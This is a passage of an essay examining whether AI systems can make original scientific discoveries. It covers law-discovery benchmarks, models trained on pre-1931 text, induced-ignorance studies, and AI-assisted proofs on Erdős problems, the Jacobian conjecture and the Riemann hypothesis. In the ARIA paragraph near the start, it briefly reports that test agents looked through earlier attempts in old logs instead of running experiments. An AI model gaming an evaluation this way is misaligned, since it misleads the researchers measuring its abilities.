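where N is the number of inputs, yᵢ is the true value and ŷᵢ is the value from the submitted equation. A complicated formula can have a small prediction error and still fail on symbolic accuracy, so the two scores together can catch the failure that Vafa and colleagues found.

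Zheng and colleagues reported that the leading models of 2025 could discover some laws, but their accuracy dropped steeply in more complex systems and with even slight measurement noise. Giving the stronger models a code interpreter sometimes lowered their scores, because they began fitting formulas too early and settled for a mediocre one, which is a failure to evaluate the formulas. These models are now more than a year old. The altered laws are close relatives of real ones, and the model is told from the start that there is a law to find, so the test does not measure whether it can notice that an accepted theory is wrong.

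*Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, asks whether models with large budgets can infer truly new rules or only simple variations on what they have seen. The simulated worlds have hidden rules, but keeping them hidden proved harder than expected. In a follow-up, ARIA (2026) reports that agents with access to old logs or shared folders sometimes looked through earlier attempts instead of doing experiments.

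### Disguising and erasing known discoveries

Another option is to disguise a real discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical vocabulary, so that a model has to reconstruct the solution. An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) indicates how much a disguise can matter.

The experiment used an open OpenAI model from 2025 with 20 billion weights. The researchers gave the model two rival explanations of the same facts and asked which one was a reinterpretation, as when Einstein kept Hendrik Lorentz's equations but gave them a new meaning. Three of the five cases were historical and two were invented. The researchers ran each case 12 times with the original names, 12 with every name replaced, and 12 with the names replaced and the statistics removed. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

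| Case | Original names | Names replaced | Names replaced, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Einstein or Lorentz | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary crystals grown together | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Without the names, the model still recognized relativity because the expression 1/√(1 − v²) identifies it, but it no longer succeeded in the other cases. Memory of the history can't fully explain this, because names also helped in the invented cases, which had no history to remember. The names may have carried useful meaning. The task only required choosing between two candidates, so this fairly small model again failed at evaluation.

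*Unlearning as Ablation* proposes the more thorough method of erasing a result from a model, together with every lemma, paraphrase and chain of reasoning that would reveal it. The model would then have to rederive the result from permitted axioms and tools. This depends on erasing knowledge cleanly, which is difficult when an idea has spread through many subjects. Leaving the idea out of the training data avoids that problem.

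### The general relativity test

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed in February 2026 training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 to see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, so the system would already have some of the main ideas behind the theory.

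*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) extends the proposal to other breakthroughs, such as evolution and quantum mechanics. An AI system could ask for experiments, and the people running the test would provide results only for experiments that were possible at the time.

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that a language model could plausibly do Einstein's deductions if someone gave it his assumptions, but he expects models to fail at forming those assumptions, which he considers the hard part. He argues that Einstein had very little data that Newton's theory could not explain, so he could not have found the new theory by summarizing observations. Einstein needed abduction, or reasoning to an explanation. According to The Decoder, Zahavy distinguishes choosing among known explanations, as a doctor does in a diagnosis, from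 inventing a cause that nobody has yet described. He thinks language models can do the first but not the second.

Einstein had few observations to work from, but his theory also had to agree with special relativity, reduce to Newton's where gravity is weak, and treat gravity and acceleration alike. A system could search for theories that satisfy such constraints even with little data. Experiments would be needed to show whether a language model would find the right constraints to impose, and Zahavy's paper makes an argument but reports no experiments.

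### What models trained on old text have done

*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), which summarizes a *Nature* feature on such attempts, describes a version of the test that Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried in March 2026. His model, Machina Mirabilis, was trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, giving answers in physical language that sounded right but showed no grasp of how the phenomena were connected.

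Hla chose the observations, so the model did not have to notice them itself. The model occasionally generated a promising candidate but did not recognize its value or develop it, so its clearest failure was in evaluation.

A smaller experiment had a similar result. The model in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) had 110 million weights and learned only from texts that put the Earth at the center of the universe. It sometimes produced fragments suggesting that the Earth moves, but it could not keep an explanation consistent over several sentences. Further training on Earth-centered astronomy made such fragments rarer. A model this weak also writes a lot of nonsense, some of which will resemble a later theory by accident.

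The largest model of this kind in April 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion weights. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* proposes testing whether the model can come up with later inventions such as the helicopter or the photocopier, but the first results are about prediction and programming.

The prediction experiment measured the model's surprise at short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. Surprise is −log₂ p divided by the text's length, where p is the probability the model assigns to the text. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. This does not measure invention, since an idea may have low surprise once someone states it even if the model would never propose it.

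Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on the old text could program by showing them a few examples of Python, a language invented some 60 years after the cutoff. With 100 attempts per problem, the models solved some, but every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and the model changed a plus sign to a minus sign to produce the decoding function.

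That success counts against Chollet's claim that a network fails on any task without a counterpart in its training data, since programming languages did not exist in 1930. He could reply that the old texts discuss ciphers and inverse operations, and that the model only had to copy the rest. The example shows some adaptation, but not enough to tell whether larger models of this kind would learn to program properly.

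Keeping later knowledge out of a model trained on old text is hard. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany, because some of its training documents had the wrong date or a modern introduction. They also used recent Claude models to train it for conversation, which influenced its behavior. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test for such leaks that uses questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model can describe events from after its cutoff, its training data probably includes later text.

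These models are also small by current standards, and the supply of old text limits how far they can grow. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. They have mostly used English text, but much of the physics leading to relativity was published in German. If such a model failed, we would learn little about whether the strongest current systems could invent a theory, although a clear success would be strong evidence that deep learning can.

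*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) points out that if AI systems could rediscover old theories but found no comparable new ones, the reason might be that the remaining theories are too complex or impossible to test.

### Making a model ignorant of one subject

Historical models lack knowledge of anything after a certain date. In *The Value of Not Knowing*, D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026) at the AI startup Lila Sciences instead removed one subject at a time to test whether ignorance would make a model more original. They thought that knowledge of a field draws a model toward the field's usual solutions, so an otherwise capable model without that knowledge may try different ones.

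They used two methods:

- They trained models with about 1 billion weights from scratch, after discarding every training document that matched a list of words and patterns for the subject.
- They took a model with 7 billion weights that already knew the subject and gave it extra training on conversations that never mentioned it. They continued until the model did badly on questions about the subject, deliberately causing catastrophic forgetting.

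Each model then proposed solutions to problems in the subject it lacked. For comparison, the researchers also asked an ordinary model of the same size, with and without instructions to pretend it had never heard of the subject. Each model produced 32 ideas for each of three questions. A much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, served as a mentor and turned every idea into a practical proposal. Another recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored all the ideas from 1 to 10 for novelty, usefulness and feasibility.

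D'Ambrosio and colleagues also converted each answer into an embedding, or list of numbers, and measured how far apart the answers were. The average distance between two sets of S answers is

d = (1/S) Σ (1 − uₛ·vₛ / (|uₛ||vₛ|))

where uₛ and vₛ are the embeddings of the two answers in pair s. The distance is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

When asked about cleaning teeth, the ordinary small model suggested adding Bluetooth to a toothbrush. The small model trained without text about dental hygiene proposed a "tongue stone", pushed around the mouth with the tongue. Its ideas scored higher for novelty but lower for feasibility, and the mentor eliminated the feasibility gap. Telling the ordinary model to pretend ignorance was much less effective.

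The small models all gave similar, generic advice on neuroevolution, which designs neural networks by mutation and selection. The ordinary small model knew little about the subject to begin with. The magazine Nautilus presents this result as a failure of the method on complex subjects, but in the 7-billion-weight models, forgetting led to more novel ideas about neuroevolution, vaccination and dental hygiene. Forgetting did not help on backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how each weight affects a network's error.

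The higher novelty partly results from the design, since a model that doesn't know about toothbrushes is unlikely to propose a better one. The usefulness scores are more informative. After the mentor's work, ideas from the 7-billion-weight models that had forgotten a subject scored significantly higher in nearly all comparisons on the three successful subjects. But another AI model gave those scores, and nobody built or tested any of the inventions. A stricter test would check whether a model without knowledge of dental care reinvents something of proven value, such as fluoride treatment.

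The study found a weakness in models that know a great deal. When the mentor was free to choose, it dropped unusual ideas and returned to conventional ones, so D'Ambrosio and colleagues had to instruct it to stay with the original idea. The mentor was better than the ignorant models at making unusual ideas workable, but it was worse at generating them and would not have selected them by itself.

### Research ideas before and after execution

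Human experts are more credible judges than another model, though they also disagree with one another. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write research ideas and had an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet propose ideas on the same topics. They rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style, and 79 experts rated them without knowing which came from the AI.

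Reviewers rated the AI ideas 5.6 out of 10 for novelty on average and the human ideas 4.8, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could have been due to chance. Reviewers agreed with one another only a little more often than they would have by chance. The system generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, but only about 200 were distinct, and the number of distinct ideas did not grow in proportion to the number generated.

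In 2025, Si and colleagues had 43 researchers each carry out an idea chosen at random from the human or AI group. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. The AI ideas no longer scored higher than the human ideas, which scored higher on many measures.

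Neither the AI system nor the first group of reviewers could tell from a proposal how well it would work. Ratings of unexecuted ideas, such as those in the Lila study, are therefore poor evidence of usefulness.

Reviewers can also mistake an unfamiliar old idea for a new one. In 2025 Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi gave 13 experts 50 AI-written research documents and asked them to look for earlier work with the same content. The experts found that 24% of the documents paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from one, without acknowledgment. Many of the documents came from a system that resembled the one in Si and colleagues' study and used the same model. Plagiarism detection software did not reliably catch the copying because the wording was new.

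### Measuring creativity by distance between words

Some tests don't use judges. In the Divergent Association Task, a person or model names ten nouns that are as different as possible. The score is the average distance between the embeddings of seven of the words, multiplied by 100. "Cat" is much farther from "thermodynamics" than from "dog".

A January 2026 study by Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared the creativity of language models with that of 100,000 people. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, but the more creative half of the participants averaged higher than any of the models, and the top tenth were further ahead. The models dated from about 2023 and 2024, so the ranking may have changed.

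This test measures only the distance between the words in one list, not whether the words are useful or whether the same list has appeared before. GPT-4 included "microscope" in about 70% of its lists, whereas the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs. A model could earn a high score every time by repeating one good list it had memorized.

### When more attempts bring few new ideas

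Different models also tend to give similar answers. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. On many other open-ended requests, answers from different models were often very similar in meaning and sometimes in wording. Asking several models for ideas may therefore add much less variety than the number of models suggests.

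The cause may lie partly in later training rather than in what the models have learned. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues argued in 2025 that people who rate answers tend to prefer familiar-sounding text, so training on their ratings makes models favor typical responses. When they asked models to write several answers with a probability for each, diversity in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, so the models could produce more varied candidates than they normally do.

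Leaving models to talk to one another does not seem to help them produce new ideas. The blog AI Central describes an experiment in which three AI agents talked for up to 1,000 rounds with no topic and no new information. Their range of ideas narrowed, and they kept rewording the same points. The researchers tried 13 remedies, including having the agents play well-known thinkers, but none worked. The post does not name the models, so it is hard to say whether newer ones would do better.

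AI Central attributes the result to the agents' lack of any stake in the real world. A simpler explanation is that the setup didn't test ideas or include a goal to judge them by, so nothing in the 1,000 rounds of conversation favored a new idea over a restatement of an old one.

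## Discoveries made by deployed systems

Open problems in mathematics avoid two weaknesses of the experiments on new ideas. Nobody knows the answers, so researchers don't have to hide them from the model, and whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. AI systems solved hundreds of open problems during 2026. For three of the best-known problems, mathematicians have said enough in public to roughly separate what the model contributed from what people did.

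### Erdős problems in 2025

For several years the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had asked why language models, which have memorized so much human knowledge, had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. In 2025 the question still had no good answer. Patel's standard is lower than Benson-Tilsen's, because a new combination of known ideas would meet it.

In October 2025 OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left more than a thousand of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers, which is useful but isn't invention. The episode embarrassed the company, according to Campfyre's *AI Disproves 80-Year-Old Erdős Conjecture*.

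A few weeks later Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, proved a version of Erdős problem 124 without human help and wrote the proof in a form a computer could check. The problem had been open for nearly 30 years. According to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案！* (2025), Bloom thought the solution was fairly easy and short, and said it might have been in the training data. The mathematician Terence Tao described such problems as the lowest-hanging fruit, but also thought AI had reached the threshold of original research.

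### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid with one-unit spacing gives about 2n such pairs, because nearly every point has four neighbors one unit away and each pair involves two points.

A different scale does better. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². From a typical grid point there are therefore 16 others at distance √65, such as the one 4 steps right and 7 up. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes one unit gives about 8n pairs. Other numbers allow more sums but need a larger grid, and Erdős showed that the method yields at least

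n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a positive constant. The exponent sinks toward 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that every arrangement has this limitation, so that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs eventually stays below n^(1+δ).

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved him wrong by finding a fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many arrangements with more than n^(1+δ) pairs. OpenAI writes that mathematicians had generally believed the square grid was essentially the best possible arrangement, so the model had to pursue the less popular side.

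The proof extends an old explanation of why the grid works. If we write a point of the grid as a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, then 65 factors into (2 + i)(2 − i)(3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor from each pair gives 4 + 7i or 8 − i, both at distance √65 from zero. Each additional pair of factors doubles the number of directions. The model replaced this number system with much larger ones that offer more such choices. In the 1960s Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved that some number systems can be enlarged forever without becoming too complicated in a technical sense. This allows the number of directions to grow at least as fast as a fixed power of n.

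Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, checked and shortened the proof at OpenAI's request. They trace its crucial ideas to Golod and Shafarevich and to two more recent groups of number theorists, but add that this attribution may be possible only "in retrospect". All the important ideas already existed, but nobody had recognized that they applied to this problem.

People supplied those parts and improved the result afterwards. For the work itself, researchers gave the model the conjecture and left it to work alone, according to Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails*. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that Daniel Litt, one of the nine, called the proof the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself. Tim Gowers, another of the nine, later noted that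 the model had used some highly non-trivial human mathematics but argued that no human should get credit for the solution, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

The experts largely agree that this was a new combination. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the tools were not novel, although their use here appears to be. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Several experts also thought a proof that Erdős was right would have been richer than a counterexample, because it would probably have required new insights that apply to other problems.

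Jacob Tsimerman, also one of the nine, attributed the model's advantage partly to stamina. It can try all the known methods and stay with an unpleasant calculation for longer than a mathematician can, without being overwhelmed. By his account, the model is good at generating candidates and following them up, which is little evidence about whether it can form a new concept. The proof still directly answers Patel's question, since it connects two fields that specialists had not connected in this way in 80 years.

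### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list using only addition and multiplication. One such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and another undoes it by sending (u, v) to (u − v², v).

The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a small region around each point. If the determinant is zero at some point, the map can flatten the region around it and lose information. The 1939 Jacobian conjecture held that if the determinant of a polynomial map is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes it.

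In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, Tao explains that for complex numbers the condition on the determinant means that the map is invertible, or can be undone, near every point. Under the conjecture, a polynomial map that can be undone near every point can therefore be undone as a whole. This isn't true of functions in general. The exponential function, eᶻ, can be undone near every point, yet it sends both 0 and 2πi to 1.

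In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a polynomial map in three variables that disproves the Jacobian conjecture. His post on X, quoted in the title of a Monash Lens article, read "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx". The map also disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension, because one can add variables that the map leaves unchanged. It does not settle the two-variable case.

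Anyone can check the result by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Tao noted that this check is extremely quick, while a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find the map. A cubic polynomial in three variables has 20 coefficients, so a map made of three such polynomials has 60. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be 3⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸, maps to test, so something must have guided the search.

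It is hard to tell what Claude Fable contributed to finding the map given as a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. According to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and Claude with work leading to the map. That leaves open whether Claude had an idea about why such a map should exist or tried many promising forms until one worked. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen tried to reconstruct a reason from the map itself. They found simple properties that explain which products of variables appear in it, but could not explain their coefficients.

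The counterexample is a new object, but mathematicians have only part of an idea to explain it. It is good evidence that a system can invent something that was not available before, but weak evidence about whether it can form new concepts. The unit distance proof is more informative about concepts because it contains an argument that people can follow.

In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) reports that a couple of days after the announcement, he asked Claude what mathematicians used to believe about the conjecture before someone found a counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found one and that the problem was still open. Its weights are frozen after training, so it normally does not retain later discoveries. If Cook was using the model that made the discovery, the reply also suggests that the model had not learned the counterexample in training.

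### The Riemann hypothesis

The third problem dates from 1859 and concerns the prime numbers, which become rarer along the number line in an irregular way. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard smooth formula predicts about 78,628, an error of 130. Bernhard Riemann connected such errors to a function of complex numbers that begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

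and extends to values of s for which the sum itself has no meaning. Apart from some zeros that are easy to find, every s at which ζ(s) = 0 has a real part between 0 and 1. If none of these real parts exceeds θ, the error in counting primes up to x grows roughly like x^θ. Riemann's hypothesis is that they all equal 1/2. For primes up to a trillion, that means an error of around a million at most, ignoring some smaller factors, whereas θ = 3/4 would allow errors of around a billion.

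On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a model's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which states only that θ is less than 1. On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, and of a generalization to a wider family of functions, that he had found with an internal Claude model. He published it as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that two independent programs accepted the proof when he checked it.

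The overall plan is short. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into three stages:

1. A long argument in number theory shows that, over certain wide ranges of x, a weighted count of primes exceeds its expected value by no more than about √x.
2. If ζ had a zero with a real part above 1/2, the count would have to break this limit somewhere, so no such zero exists.
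3. The zeros are symmetric about the line where the real part is 1/2. A zero to the left would have a partner to the right, so all of them lie on the line.

The second and third stages are well understood, and the difficulty is in the first. According to Alpöge, it descends from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler version of the problem, in which functions on a curve take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method bounds the number N of solutions of an equation. It constructs a nonzero polynomial that has a zero of multiplicity m at every solution, meaning that the polynomial and its first m − 1 derivatives all vanish there. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity, so

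N ≤ D/m

and a high multiplicity gives a strong bound.

The method doesn't transfer directly, because multiplicity depends on derivatives and whole numbers have no obvious derivative. The new proof uses divisibility instead. A nonzero whole number divisible by 2¹⁰ must be at least 1,024 in size, just as a nonzero polynomial with many zeros must have a high degree. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea of the proof as this kind of tension between high divisibility and a limit on size. The proof builds up divisibility with a chain of theta lifts, a standard way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates one more unit of multiplicity.

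### Who did what in the Riemann proof

Alpöge chose the direction. He had wanted to work on the problem since he was a student and had tried to learn every tool that might matter. He recognized one of OpenAI's published arguments as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity, looked for a way to restore it, and steered Claude toward a setting that resembled a simple case he already understood. By his account, Claude then "far outpaced" him. His main example is that Claude proposed a chain of about √X theta lifts to handle primes up to X. He says the length of this chain would astonish other mathematicians. He had little mastery of the functions involved, and he warned that his summary of Claude's parts might make no sense.

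The whole effort took less than six weeks. Alpöge's timeline, which Zvi gives in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, runs from OpenAI's release on October 6 to November 16.

Quanta Magazine judges that this proof, unlike other recent results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the AI. In a news report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skillful jockey on a very fast horse. The number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026) in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, says Alpöge may be better than anyone at getting new theorems out of AI, but doesn't know how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing power. Letting other mathematicians try the same model would help show how much is skill.

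Two functions of a novelty mechanism, evaluation and retention, took place partly outside the model. Alpöge evaluated which analogies were worth pursuing, and the published literature retained some of the ideas. An argument from OpenAI's system became a starting point for Anthropic's because OpenAI had published it and a person had read it. This outside help weakens the proof as evidence of what Claude can do alone, although human mathematicians depend on colleagues and journals in much the same way.

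### Does the proof contain a new concept?

According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao said in March 2026 that the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had linked. The second would count as a combination. As late as October, he thought the problem needed something beyond current AI, perhaps arriving in 2050.

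The first readings suggest that the proof relies heavily on existing mathematics. Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it appeared to draw on the full power of arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, which connects number theory with highly symmetric functions. An analysis of the code, reported in ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it. The rest builds the necessary tools, many of them mature theories that were not yet in Lean's library.

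Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* quotes mathematicians on the new proof's originality in the days after the announcement. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof used many things that people had toyed with but not managed to put together, while the new proof seemed to have "completely different ingredients". James Maynard, also at Oxford, said it was too early to tell how much was a conceptual breakthrough and how much was existing technique. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the proof, said they knew it was correct but not what it was.

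Work on understanding it has moved quickly. On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, cut the code to about 76,000 lines, so the original length was a poor measure of the idea's complexity. According to ITHome, Sernau expanded all the definitions into one long flat argument, looked for parts to simplify, and condensed it again, replacing some sections with entirely new arguments. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge admitted his remark about a written version of more than 250,000 pages was a joke. A guide for human readers by Rubinstein, written with the help of several AI models, runs to 265 pages and still leaves thirteen intermediate claims without a readable proof.

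The best candidate for a new concept is probably the chain of theta lifts as a replacement for multiplicity. Both notions already existed, so replacing one with the other could count as a combination of known ideas. A new concept should also make other problems easier, and there is early evidence that this one does. According to Root.cz, the company Axiom Math announced on November 29 that it had extended the method to another family of zeta functions, with a computer-checked proof that assumes three published theorems. These functions are closely related to Riemann's, so the case for a new concept would be much stronger if the chain also helped in a distant part of mathematics.

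Many researchers had assumed that proving the hypothesis would require a new theory, just as someone had to introduce negative numbers before anyone could subtract three from two. If the proof contains no such theory, they will have learned that existing mathematics could do more than they thought. The result would then be weaker evidence about whether machines can invent concepts and whether they need to.

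### Unreported failures and unknown training data

Companies announce the problems their systems solve but seldom report the failures. After OpenAI published ten results in August 2026, *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026) repeated a rumor that the team had tried about 500 problems, which would be a success rate of 2%. Calegari, who writes as Persiflage, did not know how reliable his source was but thought the figure plausible. A reader replied that OpenAI was also said to have many unreleased results, which would raise the rate. The company released 706 more results in October, but the success rate can't be calculated from those either without the number of attempts.

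This matters more for some forms of the argument against deep learning than for others. A single success refutes the claim that such systems can never solve a problem whose solution nobody has published. Ruthenis claims instead that they solve problems close to ones they know and fail elsewhere, and testing this would require comparing the solved problems with the unsolved ones. If the failures were mostly problems that resist all known methods, they would support his claim even if the successes were famous.

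The Riemann result is less open to the reasonable concern that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to be easy for it. As Zvi points out, people had named this problem in advance more often than any other. Ruthenis himself wrote that AI solving mathematics might invalidate his other predictions.

A result can be new to the world and still be close to what a model learned from its training data. The unit distance proof is new, but its ingredients were in published papers that may well have been in the training data of OpenAI's model, and outsiders can't measure how much the model had to add. In a controlled experiment, Abdulsalam and colleagues knew that their model's shortcuts were absent from its training examples, but the shortcuts had no value outside the experiment. No experiment has yet combined an important discovery with a fully known training set.

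A model might also pick up unpublished ideas. Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician in Rome, had worked for almost 12 years on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and released an incomplete draft on the same day as Alpöge. His former adviser, Brian Conrad, says Masullo avoided AI partly because he worried that a model might use his ideas without credit. Conrad also says that Masullo's approach is completely different from Alpöge and Claude's, so the draft is very unlikely to be their source.

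### Work without an automatic check

Answers to many research questions outside mathematics and programming can't be checked automatically. A model working on one of these questions could reuse existing ideas, stop at its first attempt or score its output too highly, with no software to correct it. Evaluation would then depend on the model itself, and Sutton considers evaluation the part that generative AI is missing.

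In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they regard AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. *Understanding AI* similarly suggests that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding.

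A checker can produce such a gap through training, because developers can reward a model automatically only where software can grade the answer. It can also produce one by filtering the output. A model may propose thousands of flawed arguments before one passes, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out, and the flawed ones do no harm.

The quality of the filter can greatly affect whether a system ends up with a correct solution. Suppose a model finds a correct solution once in 1,000 attempts on average and makes 5,000 attempts. With a perfect checker, it has a 99.3% chance of ending up with a correct solution. If the checker instead accepts every correct solution but also 5% of the wrong ones, it will accept about five correct solutions and 250 wrong ones on average, so a solution chosen at random from those accepted will be correct only about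 2% of the time. The model's ability to generate correct solutions is the same in both cases. Evolutionary search systems depend on a good checker for the same reason.

Software filtering probably does not fully explain the mathematical results. Outside mathematicians, rather than a proof checker, verified the unit distance proof, and they could not have read thousands of flawed versions. Unless OpenAI's staff first discarded many flawed versions, the model must have been able to reject most of its own bad arguments. But it may have learned to do so from training on problems with definite answers, and each step in a mathematical proof is either valid or not. There is no such standard for judging whether a research report has found the right question or the most important result.

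## Systems that learn or search while solving a problem

The Riemann proof doesn't show how much Claude, its expert guide and the proof checker each contributed. Researchers can measure what an added part contributes by running the same model with and without it. According to Chollet, a bare network lacks program search and weights that change during a task, and several teams have added one of the two.

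### Writing the game's rules as a program

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, present Schema, a harness for the ARC-AGI-3 games. The language model's weights stay fixed, but the harness makes it work in a particular way:

1. The model turns each picture of the game into objects and variables. It has to decide which colored cells belong together and which properties could matter.
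2. It writes the game's rules as a program that predicts what each action will do.
3. The harness tests the program against the record of earlier moves.
4. The system plans by trying out moves inside the program.
5. It plays the plan in the real game and revises the program or the plan when something unexpected happens.

In its simplest form, the test in step 3 is an equation. If sₜ is the state after t moves and aₜ is the next action, a program P passes only if

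P(sₜ, aₜ) = sₜ₊₁

for every move in the record. In the paint game, for example, a program that ignored the bucket's direction would sometimes predict the wrong result of dipping it. The mismatch would reveal the connection that Opus 4.7 missed. A program can also pass and still be wrong about something the player hasn't tried, which is why step 5 is necessary.

A program uses fewer moves when it plans them internally first. With four buttons, there are 4⁶ (4,096) possible sequences of six moves, and a computer can simulate them all almost instantly. The official score doesn't count internal calculation, as The Decoder explains, so programs that search this way have an advantage.

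| Models | With Schema | With the standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 98.98% on public games | Opus 4.8: 1.5% on semi-private games |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.35% on public games | 13.33% on public games |

Zeng and colleagues reported the Schema scores themselves, and ARC Prize did not verify them. Sol's two scores come from the same games, so they make the better comparison.

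Some of the gain comes from the rule for repeating games. If Opus 4.8 or Sol scored below 80 on a game, the team reran the game with Fable 5 or with Sol at a higher setting and kept the better score. Suppose a system scores 90 on half its attempts at a game and 50 on the other half, for an average of 70. Repeating each low attempt once and keeping the better result raises the average to 80, although the system plays no better. OpenAI's two memory settings alone also raised Sol's score on these games to 38.3%, which leaves a 57-point difference due to the game program, the repeats and other details of the setup.

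Writing the rules as a program was not enough by itself to score well. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where most scores are self-reported, lists a system called DreamTeam that also built such a program and scored 38.1% in May. Another, baseline1, scored 99.0% in July. Baseline1 may have had a better design, but newer models probably also wrote better programs.

Stronger models may not need such detailed instructions either. The harness in Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* mainly gives Claude Opus 5 a searchable log of the game and lets it run code. The model wrote 734 scripts over 25 games. According to Strands Agents, research on this approach found that it used one-sixth to one-quarter as many tokens as Schema and another specialized harness for similar scores.

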